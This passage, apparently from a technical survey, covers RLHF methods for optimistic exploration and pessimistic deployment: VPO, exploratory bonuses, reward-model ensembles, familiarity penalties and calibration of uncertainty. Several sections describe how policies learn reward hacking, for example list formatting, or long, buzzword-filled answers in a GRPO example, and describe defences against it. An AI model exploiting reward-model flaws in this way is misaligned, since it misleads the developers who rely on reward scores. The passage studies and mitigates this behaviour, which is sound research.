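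Information seeking did well in 2026 after falling behind in 2024, probably because the two studies generated candidate responses differently. In the earlier study, the candidates always came from the same weak model, so infomax could keep finding bad responses to ask about. In the later study, they came from a policy that kept improving, and most poor responses had disappeared before the information-seeking rule made its choice. Asghari and colleagues did not test double Thompson sampling, which could have done better still.

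### Optimism without bounds

An ensemble is not the only way to be optimistic. Mei and colleagues build optimism into the fitting of the reward function, with no separate measure of uncertainty. Their method, Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization (VPO), chooses the reward function that minimises

misfit to the labels − α × best achievable value.

The misfit measures how improbable the recorded choices are under the reward function, as in ordinary reward-model training. The best achievable value is the highest average reward minus KL penalty that any policy could obtain if this reward function were true. The coefficient α sets the strength of the optimism, much as the multiplier k does in an upper confidence bound.

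If few labels bear on a response, the method can raise that response's reward with little increase in misfit. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much it raises the best achievable value. Suppose again that A, B and C are equally likely under the reference policy, with β = 0.1. Raising B's reward from 1.3 to its upper bound of 2.1 lifts the best achievable value from about 1.2 to 2.0. Raising C's reward from 0.4 to its upper bound of 0.6 changes the value by less than 0.001, because the best policy would almost never choose C. The bonus therefore encourages optimism mainly about responses that might be the best.

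Because comparisons reveal only differences between rewards, adding 100 to every reward would increase the bonus by 100α without changing the fit or the best policy. Mei and colleagues prevent this by requiring the average reward to be zero under a calibration policy that developers fix in advance. The bonus then raises a response's reward if the best policy would produce it more often than the calibration policy does, and lowers it otherwise.

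The constraint also makes the method practical. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a popular method that trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, using the fact that each reward function corresponds to one best policy. Mei and colleagues use the same fact to show that the best achievable value equals

−β × average of log(policy probability / reference probability),

where the average is over the calibration policy's responses. Their algorithm is therefore DPO with one extra term, which pushes the policy away from responses that the calibration policy tends to give. The new policy then writes the next pairs for raters to compare.

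Reversing the sign of the bonus makes VPO pessimistic. When no new labels are available, it minimises misfit plus α times the best achievable value. Among reward functions that fit about equally well, it now chooses one with a low best achievable value. In the example, it would lower B's poorly supported reward. Mei and colleagues prove that the resulting policy maximises its value under the worst reward function that still fits the data well enough, with α determining how good the fit must be. In practice, the extra term pulls the policy towards the calibration policy's responses.

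They tested each sign in a separate setting. For the pessimistic version, they trained three language models on a fixed set of multiple-choice science questions. DPO's accuracy dropped significantly after 1,000 training steps, while VPO's held steady. For the optimistic version, other AI models supplied new labels during training. On summaries of Reddit posts, the optimistic policy's win rate fluctuated more than ordinary online DPO's but eventually exceeded it.

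The benefit was less clear on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark that compares chatbot answers with those of a strong model and corrects for length. After one round of training, VPO had a win rate of 22.5% and DPO had 20.5%, but after three rounds both had 22.2%. Optimism may have sped up learning without improving the final policy on this measure.

### A bonus that can cancel itself

Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, argue that the theory behind optimistic exploration bonuses has a flaw. They say such a bonus must most strongly encourage responses that earlier policies rarely produced. But they prove that, under the usual KL penalty, rewarding the best achievable value does not change the policy, because the bonus becomes a constant when the reward is rewritten in terms of its own best policy.

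The proof covers the bonus without a calibration constraint. Without that constraint, adding the same amount to every reward increases the bonus but doesn't change the policy. VPO's constraint prevents this, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that the bonus in VPO's working algorithm is effective. They treat this bonus and those of two similar methods as special cases of their own scheme.

The problem is worse when developers replace the KL divergence with certain other measures of distance between policies. The bonus then raises rewards most for responses that the reference policy already favours, because the penalty keeps the best policy close to the reference and the bonus raises rewards for responses that the best policy is likely to give.

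To offset this pull, Li and colleagues add a term to the reward inside the bonus. The term depends on the reference policy. In the simplest versions, the bonus then grows as the trained policy gives less probability to the reference policy's responses, which leaves more for unusual ones. The bonus needs no additional samples. To avoid making good answers less likely, they apply it only to responses that lost their comparisons.

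They trained two language models for three rounds, using labels from a reward model. The table shows how often each policy's responses beat those of its starting model.

| Method | Mistral, KL | Mistral, Hellinger distance | Llama 3, KL | Llama 3, Hellinger distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 78.4% | 72.7% | 73.1% | 71.1% |
| Uncorrected bonus | 78.4% | 71.5% | 73.1% | 68.2% |
| VPO | 78.6% | – | 71.6% | – |
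| Corrected bonus, three versions | 79.7–81.0% | 74.0–75.7% | 74.3–75.0% | 71.7–73.3% |

As the proof predicts, the uncorrected bonus made no difference under the KL penalty. It made results worse under the Hellinger distance, one of the alternatives to KL. The corrected bonus helped in every column, but the gains were small, and the variety of the sampled text barely changed.

The gains were larger on a harder test. Li and colleagues selected 12,000 mathematics problems that a language model had failed to solve in two attempts, and used a program to check the answers. Averaged over three benchmarks, at least one of 16 attempts was correct on 56.9% of problems with DPO and on 61.9% to 62.8% with the corrected bonus. Exploration seems to matter most when the starting model rarely finds a good answer.

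In practice, this remedy uses low probability under the reference policy as a proxy for uncertainty. Unlike an upper confidence bound, the bonus therefore does not shrink as labels accumulate, so developers must limit it another way.

### Comparing the wrong pairs

An optimistic policy may choose the right response to ask about but compare it with the wrong one. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, show that this can delay learning almost indefinitely. They measure regret, the total shortfall from the best policy over all rounds. Regret grows linearly if the shortfall per round doesn't shrink, meaning the policy isn't learning.

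Their first example has three responses, one with a true reward of 1 and two with a true reward of 0. The calibration policy mostly gives the good response, so VPO measures the other two against it. If the first query compares the two bad responses, their rewards relative to the good one are still unknown, so the optimistic fit gives at least one of them the highest possible reward and the good response the lowest. The new policy then almost never produces the good response. VPO draws both responses in a query from this policy, so the next query almost certainly compares the two bad responses again and doesn't show how either compares with the good one.

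Li and Yan prove that, with probability at least 16%, the policy stays at least 0.5 below the best one for exp(R/β)/2 rounds, where R is the largest reward the model allows. If R/β is 10, that is about 11,000 rounds. They report that InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with human feedback, worked best with β around 0.01 to 0.02. With R = 1 and β = 0.02, that is more than 10²¹ rounds.

This seems to contradict a theorem of Mei and colleagues, which states that VPO's regret grows only with the square root of the number of rounds. But their bound also contains a factor that grows exponentially with the size of the rewards divided by β, so it may be too loose to be useful until after an enormous number of rounds. Li and Yan show that some such dependence is unavoidable for this algorithm, but their example requires a calibration policy that gives the best response more than half the time,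 which developers would not normally have.

An obvious fix, comparing each new response with one from the reference policy, fails when that policy is weak, because almost any new response wins. Li and Yan's second example has two good responses, one better than the other by 2, and a reference policy that nearly always gives a terrible one. Both good responses keep beating the terrible one, so the labels don't show which of the two is better. The guaranteed harm is smaller here, a shortfall of at least 0.01 with a probability of at least 1/64, but it can again last for exponentially many rounds.

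To fix this, Li and Yan take one response from the current policy and the other from the previous one, and use the latest policy for calibration. The opponent then improves along with the policy. The exponential factor disappears, and the regret over T rounds grows as T^((β+1)/(β+2)), which is close to the square root of T when β is small. The proof covers a fixed set of responses without prompts, and they did not test the method on language models. Feng and Fu (2025), in *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation*, also pair a newer policy with an older one, and prove a square-root bound for an algorithm based on Thompson sampling.

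Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, proposed a similar remedy and did test it on a language model. They replace the best achievable value in the bonus with the predicted chance of beating an opponent policy. Because this chance is always between 0 and 1, a huge imagined reward cannot produce a huge bonus. After each period of training, the new policy becomes the opponent for the next. The number of labels needed then grows with the seventh power of the reward range, which is still steep but no longer exponential.

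In a side experiment with plain DPO, Chen and colleagues compared two sources for the second response. Between the second and third rounds, the win rate against the starting model rose from 87.0% to 91.2% when both responses came from the current policy, but only from 86.8% to 89.4% when the second came from the starting model. This fits the argument that wins against a weak opponent soon stop being informative.

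The gain from their full method was modest. On new prompts similar to the training prompts, it beat the starting model in 73.3% of comparisons, and DPO did so in 72.4%. On AlpacaEval 2.0, it scored 40.1% and DPO scored 36.1%. Its answers were slightly longer than DPO's, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the bonus, since longer answers can increase it.

The choice of which responses to pair also affects whether raters can catch reward hacking. Suppose a policy has learned to write every answer as a list because the reward model overrates lists. If both responses in each query come from this policy, raters only compare lists with lists, and their labels don't show whether lists are better than other formats. Including a response from before the policy started doing this would let a careful rater correct the error. Neither optimism about individual responses nor variance among 16 similar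 candidates guarantees such a pair.

### When random selection does as well

Gleave and Irving tested two rules for choosing queries on real human comparisons of summaries, and neither did significantly better than choosing at random. One rule chose the pairs on which their ensemble's predictions varied most. The other, a form of Thompson sampling, picked a random ensemble member and chose the example it scored highest. Gleave and Irving think the rules probably didn't help because the ensemble's uncertainty was only weakly related to its actual errors, and choosing by poor uncertainty estimates is close to choosing at random.

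*Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) reports a similar result for newer language models trained with online DPO. Active selection offered little or no benefit over random sampling, and this held across several judges, including GPT-5. The paper explains that modern models have already learned a great deal from pretraining, and that responses sampled from the current policy are varied enough that a random pair is usually informative.

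The second reason fits the results of Asghari and colleagues, whose version with random pairs also did much better than offline training. However, *Random Is Hard to Beat* tested only one strategy, which selected prompts by entropy and then filtered pairs by their difference in reward. Entropy can be high because raters disagree or because many answers are equally good, so this strategy may have used labels on questions that more data could not settle. The models were also small, and the paper leaves open what would happen with 70 billion parameters or more.

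The positive and negative results also differ in the source of their labels. The tenfold savings at Google DeepMind came from simulated raters that follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, which is also the model the learner assumes. Gleave and Irving used human labels, which need not follow any such model.

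## How can a deployed policy be made to avoid uncertain rewards?

To make a policy cautious, developers need to lower the reward where it is uncertain. They can score each response by its lower confidence bound, take the lowest score from an ensemble of reward models, subtract a penalty from the scores of responses that look unfamiliar, or train the reward model to give low scores wherever the labels allow it. These methods have reduced reward hacking in most published tests. Their success depends on how heavily developers weight the uncertainty and on whether the estimated uncertainty is high where the reward model is wrong.

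### The worst reward function that fits the data

Many reward functions fit a limited set of comparisons. A pessimistic method scores each policy by its lowest expected reward under any of these functions, then chooses the policy with the highest score. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analysed this max-min rule for RLHF. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as the numbers that a language model computes in its last layer. The comparisons give a best estimate of the weights and a region around it that very probably contains the true weights. The region is wider in directions that the comparisons tested less.

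The worst case over this region has a simple form:

pessimistic value = estimated value − size of the region × how poorly the data cover the policy

Coverage is poor if the policy's responses rely on features whose weights the comparisons hardly tested. When the policy gives one response to one prompt, the rule picks the response with the highest lower bound.

Zhu and colleagues construct a case with four possible responses in which the policy that maximises the most likely reward falls short of the best policy by at least 0.1 on average, for any number of comparisons above one. The pessimistic policy's shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons. As in Jin and colleagues' analysis, this guarantee requires good data only on the best policy's responses. In general, no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor. But the bound grows exponentially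 with the range of possible rewards, so it can be very loose when some responses are far better than others.

Comparisons show only differences between rewards, so a cautious rule can penalize responses for uncertainty that doesn't affect their ranking. Suppose two responses share one feature and differ in another. Comparing them gives information about the weight of the second feature but none about the first, so the lower bound on either response's reward can be extremely low. Yet the shared feature adds the same amount to both rewards and cannot affect which response is better. Zhu and colleagues remove this irrelevant uncertainty by measuring every response against a fixed reference, for which they suggest the most common features in the data.

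### Combining the scores of several reward models

Finding the worst plausible reward function is impractical for a large neural network. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar et al., 2023) instead used an ensemble of five reward models and tested three rules for combining their scores. The table applies these rules to two invented responses. The models score the first response 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 3.8, and they all score the second 1.3.

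| Rule | First response | Second response |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.60 | 1.30 |
| Minimum | 0.90 | 1.30 |
| Mean − 0.5 × variance | 0.99 | 1.30 |

One enthusiastic model is enough to make the mean prefer the first response. The other two rules prefer the second.

Coste and colleagues followed the design of Gao and colleagues, using a "gold" reward model of 7 billion parameters in place of human raters. In some runs they reversed 25% of its labels to imitate disagreement among people. They then used the learned reward models to select the best of up to 12,500 responses. With reward models of 44 million parameters, ensembles raised the final gold reward by about 30% over the average single model when the labels were clean, and by about 75% when they were noisy. When selecting from many responses, using the ensemble's mean reward led to a decline in the gold reward if the labels were noisy,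 while using its minimum or penalizing its variance prevented the decline.

Reinforcement learning was harder to control. Without a KL penalty, the two cautious rules reduced the decline but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 prevented the decline without notably lowering performance. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which noticeably lowered performance. The cautious rules therefore allowed the policy to move further from its starting point.

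Measurements of disagreement during training support this explanation. With noisy labels, the variance among the five reward models grew about 2.5-fold when the policy optimised their mean, but only by about 20% when it optimised the mean minus a variance penalty. The penalised policy mostly kept to outputs on which the models agreed.

In the experiment, the same model supplied the labels and the final scores, so the raters could not be systematically wrong, which favoured ensembles. None of the three rules protects against errors that all ensemble members share, such as the preference for lists that Eisenstein and colleagues found.

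### One formula for optimism and pessimism

Hahami and colleagues show that all three rules are special or limiting cases of one expression. Suppose that the developers' beliefs about a response's reward form a probability distribution. An imaginary adversary may replace it with a less favourable one, but must pay β times the KL divergence between the two. The effective reward is the lowest total the adversary can achieve:

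effective reward = minimum of (average reward under the new distribution + β × KL(new ‖ original))

The adversary does best by multiplying the probability of each possible reward r by exp(−r/β) and rescaling. The minimum is then

−β × log(average of exp(−r/β)),

where the average is over the original distribution.

If that distribution is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the adversary shifts it down by σ²/β without changing its width. The shift costs σ²/(2β), so the effective reward is

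μ − σ²/β + σ²/(2β) = μ − σ²/(2β).

The optimistic version starts from the best policy under a KL penalty with weight β. This policy multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(r/β), where r is the reward. If the reward is uncertain, one can average this factor over the reward's possible values. Because the exponential curves upward, a chance of a high reward raises the average more than an equal chance of a low reward reduces it. Converting the average back into a reward gives β × log(average of exp(r/β)), which equals μ + σ²/(2β) if the reward is normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ².

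Responses A and B from the earlier example have estimated rewards of 1.0 and 1.3, with standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.8. Their variances are 0.01 and 0.64.

| β | A, pessimistic | B, pessimistic | A, optimistic | B, optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.95 | −1.90 | 1.05 | 4.50 |
| 1 | 0.995 | 0.98 | 1.005 | 1.62 |
| 2 | 0.9975 | 1.14 | 1.0025 | 1.46 |

The optimistic score favours B every time, so B is the more attractive response to ask about. The pessimistic score favours A by a wide margin when β is 0.1 and by only 0.015 when β is 1. It switches to B at β = 1.05, so the cautious developers deploy B when β is 2. The same data and principle can therefore lead to either decision, depending on the weight of caution.

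Ranking A narrowly above B also changes little if the policy keeps some randomness, because users would still see B often. With β = 1 and the three original responses equally likely under the reference policy, the pessimistic policy gives A a probability of 39.6% and B 39.0%. Without the penalty, B's probability would be 47%.

Hahami and colleagues use the same β for the adversary and for the policy's KL penalty, but only for simplicity. The KL penalty's β limits how far the policy may move, while the adversary's β determines how much uncertainty counts against a response. If the two are tied together, strengthening the KL penalty weakens the penalty on uncertainty, which developers can avoid by using a separate multiplier.

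As β grows, the adversary has less freedom and the effective reward approaches the mean score. As β approaches zero, the effective reward approaches the lowest score in the ensemble. The variance rule is exact when the scores follow a bell curve but can be very inaccurate otherwise. If eight of ten reward models score a response at 2 and the other two at −1, the mean is 1.4 and the variance is 1.44. With β = 0.1, the exact expression gives −0.84, but the variance rule gives −5.8, far below the lowest score of −1.

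Small ensembles also give poor estimates of variance. Hahami and colleagues put the typical error at 71% for five members. For response B, an error of that size in either direction puts the pessimistic score anywhere from 0.75 to 1.21 when β is 1, so chance could easily decide whether B beats A. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance formula for small ensembles, because finer details of the distribution are even harder to estimate. Their paper is purely theoretical and does not test whether setting the penalty at 1/(2β) works better than tuning it.

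The derivation leaves open whether developers should be pessimistic at all. If μ were a correct average over everything the developers knew, deploying the response with the highest μ would maximise the expected true reward without any penalty. A penalty makes sense because ordinary reward models don't meet this condition. They can give high scores to responses for which they have almost no evidence, and choosing the highest-scoring response then favours those responses. A penalty also makes sense if a harmful response does more harm than an unusually good one does good.

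### Penalising unfamiliar answers

*Curiosity* is an exploration technique in reinforcement learning that gives an agent a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. One version trains a predictor network to reproduce a fixed network's output on situations the agent has already seen. The predictor makes larger errors on new situations, so its error can serve as the bonus. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) turns this bonus into a penalty for best-of-N.

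Their fixed network consists of the first layers of the reward model. They sample ordinary responses from the language model and train a small predictor to reproduce the features that these layers compute. This requires prompts but no human labels. At deployment, they score each candidate as

reward − λ × squared prediction error.

They tested this with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and a reward model called OASST. The predictor learned only from responses to GSM8K, a set of school-level math problems. The harder transfer test used MATH-500, which has more difficult math problems, and BigBench-Hard, which covers other kinds of reasoning. The table gives the highest accuracy at any N, followed by accuracy at N = 512.

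| Benchmark | Reward model only | Penalty only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% → 71.5% | 81.3% → 80.3% | 82.6% → 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% → 8.5% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 12.3% → 10.1% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3% → 1.7% | 22.9% → 22.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |

On GSM8K, adding the penalty raised accuracy at N = 512 by almost 10 percentage points. Stopping at a smaller N would have achieved part of this gain without the penalty. Peak accuracy was 3.3 points higher with the penalty than without it. But developers without an answer key may not know which N gives peak accuracy, and the penalty greatly reduces the accuracy lost by choosing N poorly.

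On the two harder benchmarks, the penalty worked better without the reward model. Yu and colleagues explain that the reward model was so unreliable on these benchmarks that using its scores made the results worse. The penalty alone picks the most typical response, which is reasonable if typical answers are right more often than the answers the reward model scores highest.

The format of the answers may also explain some of the improvement. In one example, a long, incorrect solution that did not end with the answer in the requested format ranked first among 1,000 responses by reward, but 996th once the penalty was included. On another problem, a short, correct and properly formatted solution rose from 976th to first. An accuracy of 1.7% on BigBench-Hard is also far below what guessing would achieve on its many multiple-choice questions. This suggests that the reward model often selected responses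 without a recognisable answer, which a preference for typical responses would avoid. If so, some of the improvement comes from following format instructions, and the improvement might be smaller on open-ended tasks.

Accuracy also depended on the strength of the penalty. Yu and colleagues put both scores on a common scale and varied the penalty's share of the total. In this comparison, accuracy at N = 512 was 71.2% with no penalty, 72.5% with a share of 0.2 and 81.0% with a share of 0.8. The type of features mattered as well. When the predictor had to reproduce the output of a random network, accuracy never exceeded 74.9% at N = 512. Predictors that fitted the reward model's features more closely were no better at this task, and the most accurate ones led to slightly worse selections, apparently because they could also reproduce the features of unusual responses.

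Like Miao and colleagues' distance measure, the prediction error stays high even after raters label many similar responses, unless developers retrain the predictor.

### Training the reward model to be pessimistic

Another option is to build caution into the reward model, so that any later optimisation can treat its scores as they are. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, start with an ordinary reward model and fine-tune it to minimise

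(reward of its own best-of-N choices − reward of reference responses) + weight × misfit to the labels.

In each step, the language model writes 64 responses to a prompt, and the current reward model selects the one with the highest reward. Training then pushes that reward down relative to the reward of a reference response. The reward stays high if lowering it would worsen the fit to the labels, but falls if few labels bear on the response. The pessimistic version of VPO makes a similar trade-off, but it trains the policy directly and keeps the KL penalty.

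Xu and colleagues tested whether caution in the reward model could replace the KL penalty. They trained policies with 1 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts and had a larger language model compare the summaries with human-written ones. The table shows how often each policy's summary won, with the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy in brackets.

| Reward model | With KL penalty | Without KL penalty |
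|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% (9.2) | 7.2% (192.6) |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% (11.6) | 40.8% (114.0) |

Without the KL penalty, the ordinary reward model led to severe reward hacking, but the pessimistic one did not. With the pessimistic reward model, adding the KL penalty made the summaries worse. Xu and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty can exclude good policies only because they are far from the reference policy.

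The best result was still almost the same as the standard method's, 40.8% against 40.2%. On this task, pessimistic training could replace the KL penalty but did not clearly improve on it. The gain was larger for best-of-64, where the win rate rose from 32.0% to 39.2%. It was also larger on a task of continuing film reviews in a positive tone, where the policy scored 98.3 out of 100 and the best competing method scored 95.0. The model that measured positivity had also supplied the training labels, so again the raters could not be systematically wrong.

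### One worst case for the whole policy

A separate penalty on each response can be more pessimistic than the data justify. Suppose a policy answers two prompts, and its answers have rewards of 1 + w and 1 − w, where w is an unknown number between −0.8 and 0.8. Each answer has a lower bound of 0.2, so a rule that penalises them separately values the policy at 0.2 on average. But w cancels out when the two rewards are averaged, so the average reward is exactly 1. The rule would therefore reject this policy in favour of one with a reward known to be 0.5.

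In *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024) look for a single reward function that is worst for the policy as a whole, as Zhu and colleagues do, and prove that this is less conservative than penalising each response separately. They estimate uncertainty by how much a response's features in the reward model's last layer differ from those in the training data, so they need only one reward model. In a test with simulated raters, this estimate rose as the learned reward drifted away from the gold reward. An ensemble of three smaller models tracked the gap less well, especially on summaries.

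The method also subtracts the reward of a set of reference responses under the same worst-case function. This keeps the policy from becoming too conservative, because uncertainty that affects both sets of responses equally cancels out. GPT-4 and human judges compared the resulting policy with several alternatives. The table shows the percentages of wins and losses, and the rest were ties.

| Opponent | Assistant dialogues | Reddit summaries |
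|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 31.0 – 20.0 | 75 – 18 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning with reference responses | 35.5 – 25.0 | 55 – 39 |
| Penalty on each response, same uncertainty estimate | 36.0 – 24.5 | 67 – 30 |
| Zhang and colleagues' method without reference responses | 36.5 – 30.5 | 74 – 17 |

The full method beat the separate penalties on both tasks, but it also used reference responses, which they did not. On summaries, the reference responses seem to have made most of the difference, because without them the method lost to the full version about as heavily as ordinary reinforcement learning did. The experiment is therefore consistent with the argument for a single worst case but does not isolate its effect.

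### The price of a cautious policy

A rule that keeps B from users in case it is bad will also do so when B is good. If B's true reward is 1.5 and A's is 1.0, deploying A gives up 0.5 in reward every time a user sends the prompt.

The loss is largest for rules that treat all unfamiliar responses alike. Yu and colleagues criticise an earlier best-of-N method for this. The method keeps the distribution of selected responses close to the language model's own. It prevented accuracy from falling as N grew, but rarely beat ordinary best-of-N with a well-chosen N. Penalising responses individually makes it easier to select a good answer that is only slightly unusual. However, a penalty based on familiarity still lowers the ranking of an original solution, even if the reward model scores it correctly.

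Some methods reduce the influence of uncertain scores without lowering them. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for GRPO, a training method that samples a group of responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. In the paper's example, the prompt asks for a brief tip. A concise answer scores 8, but a long answer full of bold text and buzzwords scores 20 and raises the average to 9. Training would then strongly reinforce the long answer and slightly discourage the concise one.

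Their remedy multiplies each response's training signal by

variance of true rewards in the group / (variance of true rewards in the group + the response's own uncertainty variance).

If the reward model is very uncertain about the long answer, that answer's training signal shrinks almost to zero. This is milder than pessimism, because training still slightly reinforces an uncertain response with a high score. It also solves only part of the problem, because the formula compares every score with the ordinary average of the group. The concise answer is still below that average, so training still discourages it.

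### Can the uncertainty estimate be trusted?

Most of these methods assume that the expected size of the reward error never exceeds some increasing function of the measured uncertainty, so low uncertainty guarantees a small expected error. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* states this assumption explicitly, and its method of discounting uncertain rewards reduced reward hacking by up to 93.6% in simple grid worlds and simulated robots. The assumption fails when the error is large but the measured uncertainty is low, and changing the penalty weight cannot fix this.

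Developers can check part of the assumption by testing calibration, which means comparing predicted probabilities with how often the predicted outcomes occur. *RewardUQ* extends this test to confidence bounds. It groups comparisons by the predicted lower bound on the chance that a response wins, then compares the average bound in each group with the share of wins. If the average bound is 70% but the responses won only 60% of the time, the bound was too high by 10 percentage points. An upper bound fails when it is too low.

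Good calibration is not enough, because useless bounds of 0% and 100% would always pass this test. *RewardUQ* therefore also counts how often the reward intervals of two responses do not overlap, and how often the model's preference is right in those cases. A useful model is often confident but rarely confident about the wrong response. The second property matters more for a cautious policy, because an uncertainty penalty barely lowers the score of a response that the model confidently overrates.

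The usual training labels make calibration harder because, as Hahami and colleagues point out, a rater who is 51% sure that a response is better gives it the same label as one who is 99% sure. They suggest collecting raters' confidence and training with a scoring rule that rewards accurate probabilities. They also suggest that tuning the penalty weight in an ensemble may partly compensate for poor calibration, which a weight fixed by theory would not do.

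Pan and colleagues calibrate their intervals with conformal prediction. They train a reward model to predict a range of possible ratings, set aside 20% of the training data, and adjust the width of the intervals until about 90% contain the actual rating. On three datasets, they then evaluated the half of the test responses with the narrowest intervals. On the hardest dataset, the reward model explained 54% of the variation in ratings for this half, compared with 36% for a random half and 53% for the best competing method. Narrow intervals therefore identified more reliable predictions, but the improvement over existing methods was small.

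The guarantee that 90% of intervals contain the rating holds only for responses like those set aside. Policy optimisation favours responses that score unusually high, and these can be very different from the set-aside responses. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that a severe shift may make the intervals unreliable. They test predictions on fixed datasets and leave broader tests of policy training to future work. A cautious policy therefore needs, at a minimum, calibration on fixed data, and it also needs fresh checks on the responses that optimisation produces.

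*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes Dynalize, a method that makes such checks during training without needing an uncertainty estimate. Dynalize finds unwanted patterns in the policy's responses, has a judge penalise them, and updates the penalties as training continues. In clinical counselling and creative writing, it allowed longer training and gave better responses than the reward model alone. Without it, patterns that the reward model scored highly spread to most responses. Retraining the reward model on the discovered behaviours did not prevent hacking and raised its test accuracy only from 78.48% to 78.61%. Such penalties can catch errors that every reward model makes with confidence, if the judge recognises them as errors.

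## What is gained by separating the querying policy from the deployed one?

Theory supports using one policy to choose queries and another to answer users, and this has worked well for simulated robots whose true rewards are known. There is less evidence for language models, because most experiments on them have combined carefully chosen queries with an ordinary final policy.

### Counting the cost of queries

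Regret is the shortfall from the best policy. Cumulative regret adds up the shortfall of every response the learner tries, while simple regret counts only the shortfall of the deployed policy. Suppose response A is the best available, with a true reward of 1.0, and response B has a true reward of 0.2. Ten queries that include B add 8 to the cumulative regret, but if the developers then deploy a policy that always gives A, the simple regret is zero.

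Cumulative regret is the right measure for the slot-machine gambler, but developers who keep their queries away from users should be judged by simple regret. They can keep asking about B for as long as the answers might change what they deploy, whereas a learner whose every trial counts has to abandon B once it is probably worse. This reasoning holds only if queries are harmless, because simple regret doesn't count the harm done when a response disturbs raters or tricks them into giving a wrong label.

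In *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback*, Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues prove what they describe as the first Bayesian guarantee on simple regret for learning from preferences between whole sequences of actions. Their method starts from existing comparisons, which may come from a rater of below-average competence, and then explores without regard to the quality of what it shows raters. An approximate version did better than existing methods in simulations and image generation.

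A learner can also turn low cumulative regret into low simple regret without a separate final policy, by deploying one of its past querying policies at random. If 400 queries produced a cumulative regret of 40, a randomly chosen querying policy has an average regret of 0.1. When cumulative regret grows with the square root of the number of queries T, this average shrinks as 1/√T. A separate final policy therefore has to offer something beyond that rate, such as a guarantee for every prompt or a way to avoid the querying policies' exploratory choices.

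### How AE-Borda connects queries to deployment

Mehta, Belakaria and colleagues (2023), in *Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration*, designed an algorithm, AE-Borda, that uses both bounds. It scores each response by its chance of beating a response drawn at random, which is called its Borda score. If the opponent really is random, every label is a noisy but unbiased measurement of this score, so the algorithm can treat comparisons as ratings of single responses. It works as follows:

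1. Collect some labels on randomly chosen prompts and responses.
2. Estimate the Borda score of every response, with an upper and a lower confidence bound.
3. For each prompt, find the highest upper bound and the highest lower bound among its responses. Choose the prompt where the gap between these two numbers is largest.
4. For that prompt, take the response with the highest upper bound and have a rater compare it with a random response.
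5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the labels run out. Then, for every prompt, return the response with the highest lower bound found in any round.

The earlier example of A, B and C shows how step 3 works, using reward bounds in place of Borda scores. The highest upper bound is B's 2.1 and the highest lower bound is A's 0.9, so the gap is 1.2. Suppose a second prompt has one response with bounds of 2.8 and 3.0 and another with bounds of −3 and 1. The second response's reward is very uncertain, but it can't be the best, so the gap for this prompt is only 0.2. AE-Borda therefore chooses the first prompt and asks about B, though it would return A if the labels ran out now.

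The proof uses both bounds. Suppose that all true scores lie within their bounds. On any prompt, the best response scores no more than the highest upper bound, and the returned response scores no less than the highest lower bound, so the loss is at most the gap between those two bounds. The algorithm queries the prompt with the largest gap, so no prompt's loss can exceed that gap. On the queried prompt, the gap is no larger than the distance between the optimistic response's own upper and lower bounds. A rater judges that response, so each label narrows the interval that currently limits the worst loss.

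Mehta and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the final policy's shortfall on its worst prompt is at most proportional to C/√T, where T is the number of labels and C depends on how complex the reward function can be. For a weighted sum of d features, C grows roughly as d × log T. For a common class of flexible smooth functions with d input dimensions, it grows as (log T)^(d+1). With ten dimensions and a million labels, (log T)^(d+1) is about 3.5 trillion, while √T is only 1,000, so the bound is too large to be useful.

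The theorem also assumes that the learner can query any response to any prompt, that differences in reward produce comparable differences in Borda score, and that the reward and Borda functions are smooth to a known degree. Mehta and colleagues checked the last assumption on randomly generated reward functions. In settings where the reward depended on both prompt and response, the Borda function was smoother than the reward function in at least 89% of cases.

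Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) argue in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* that the assumption is restrictive. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the Borda score generally isn't, because the Bradley-Terry formula is nonlinear. They also object to the random opponent because it makes most comparisons too one-sided to be informative.

In their simulations, Mehta and colleagues gave AE-Borda up to 500 comparisons on each of ten random reward functions. It had lower regret, for both the typical prompt and the worst one, than two simpler rules: choosing prompts and responses at random, and choosing only the prompts at random. All three methods used the same pessimistic final step, so the experiment shows the value of AE-Borda's query rule but not of separating the querying policy from the deployed one.

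### The language-model version

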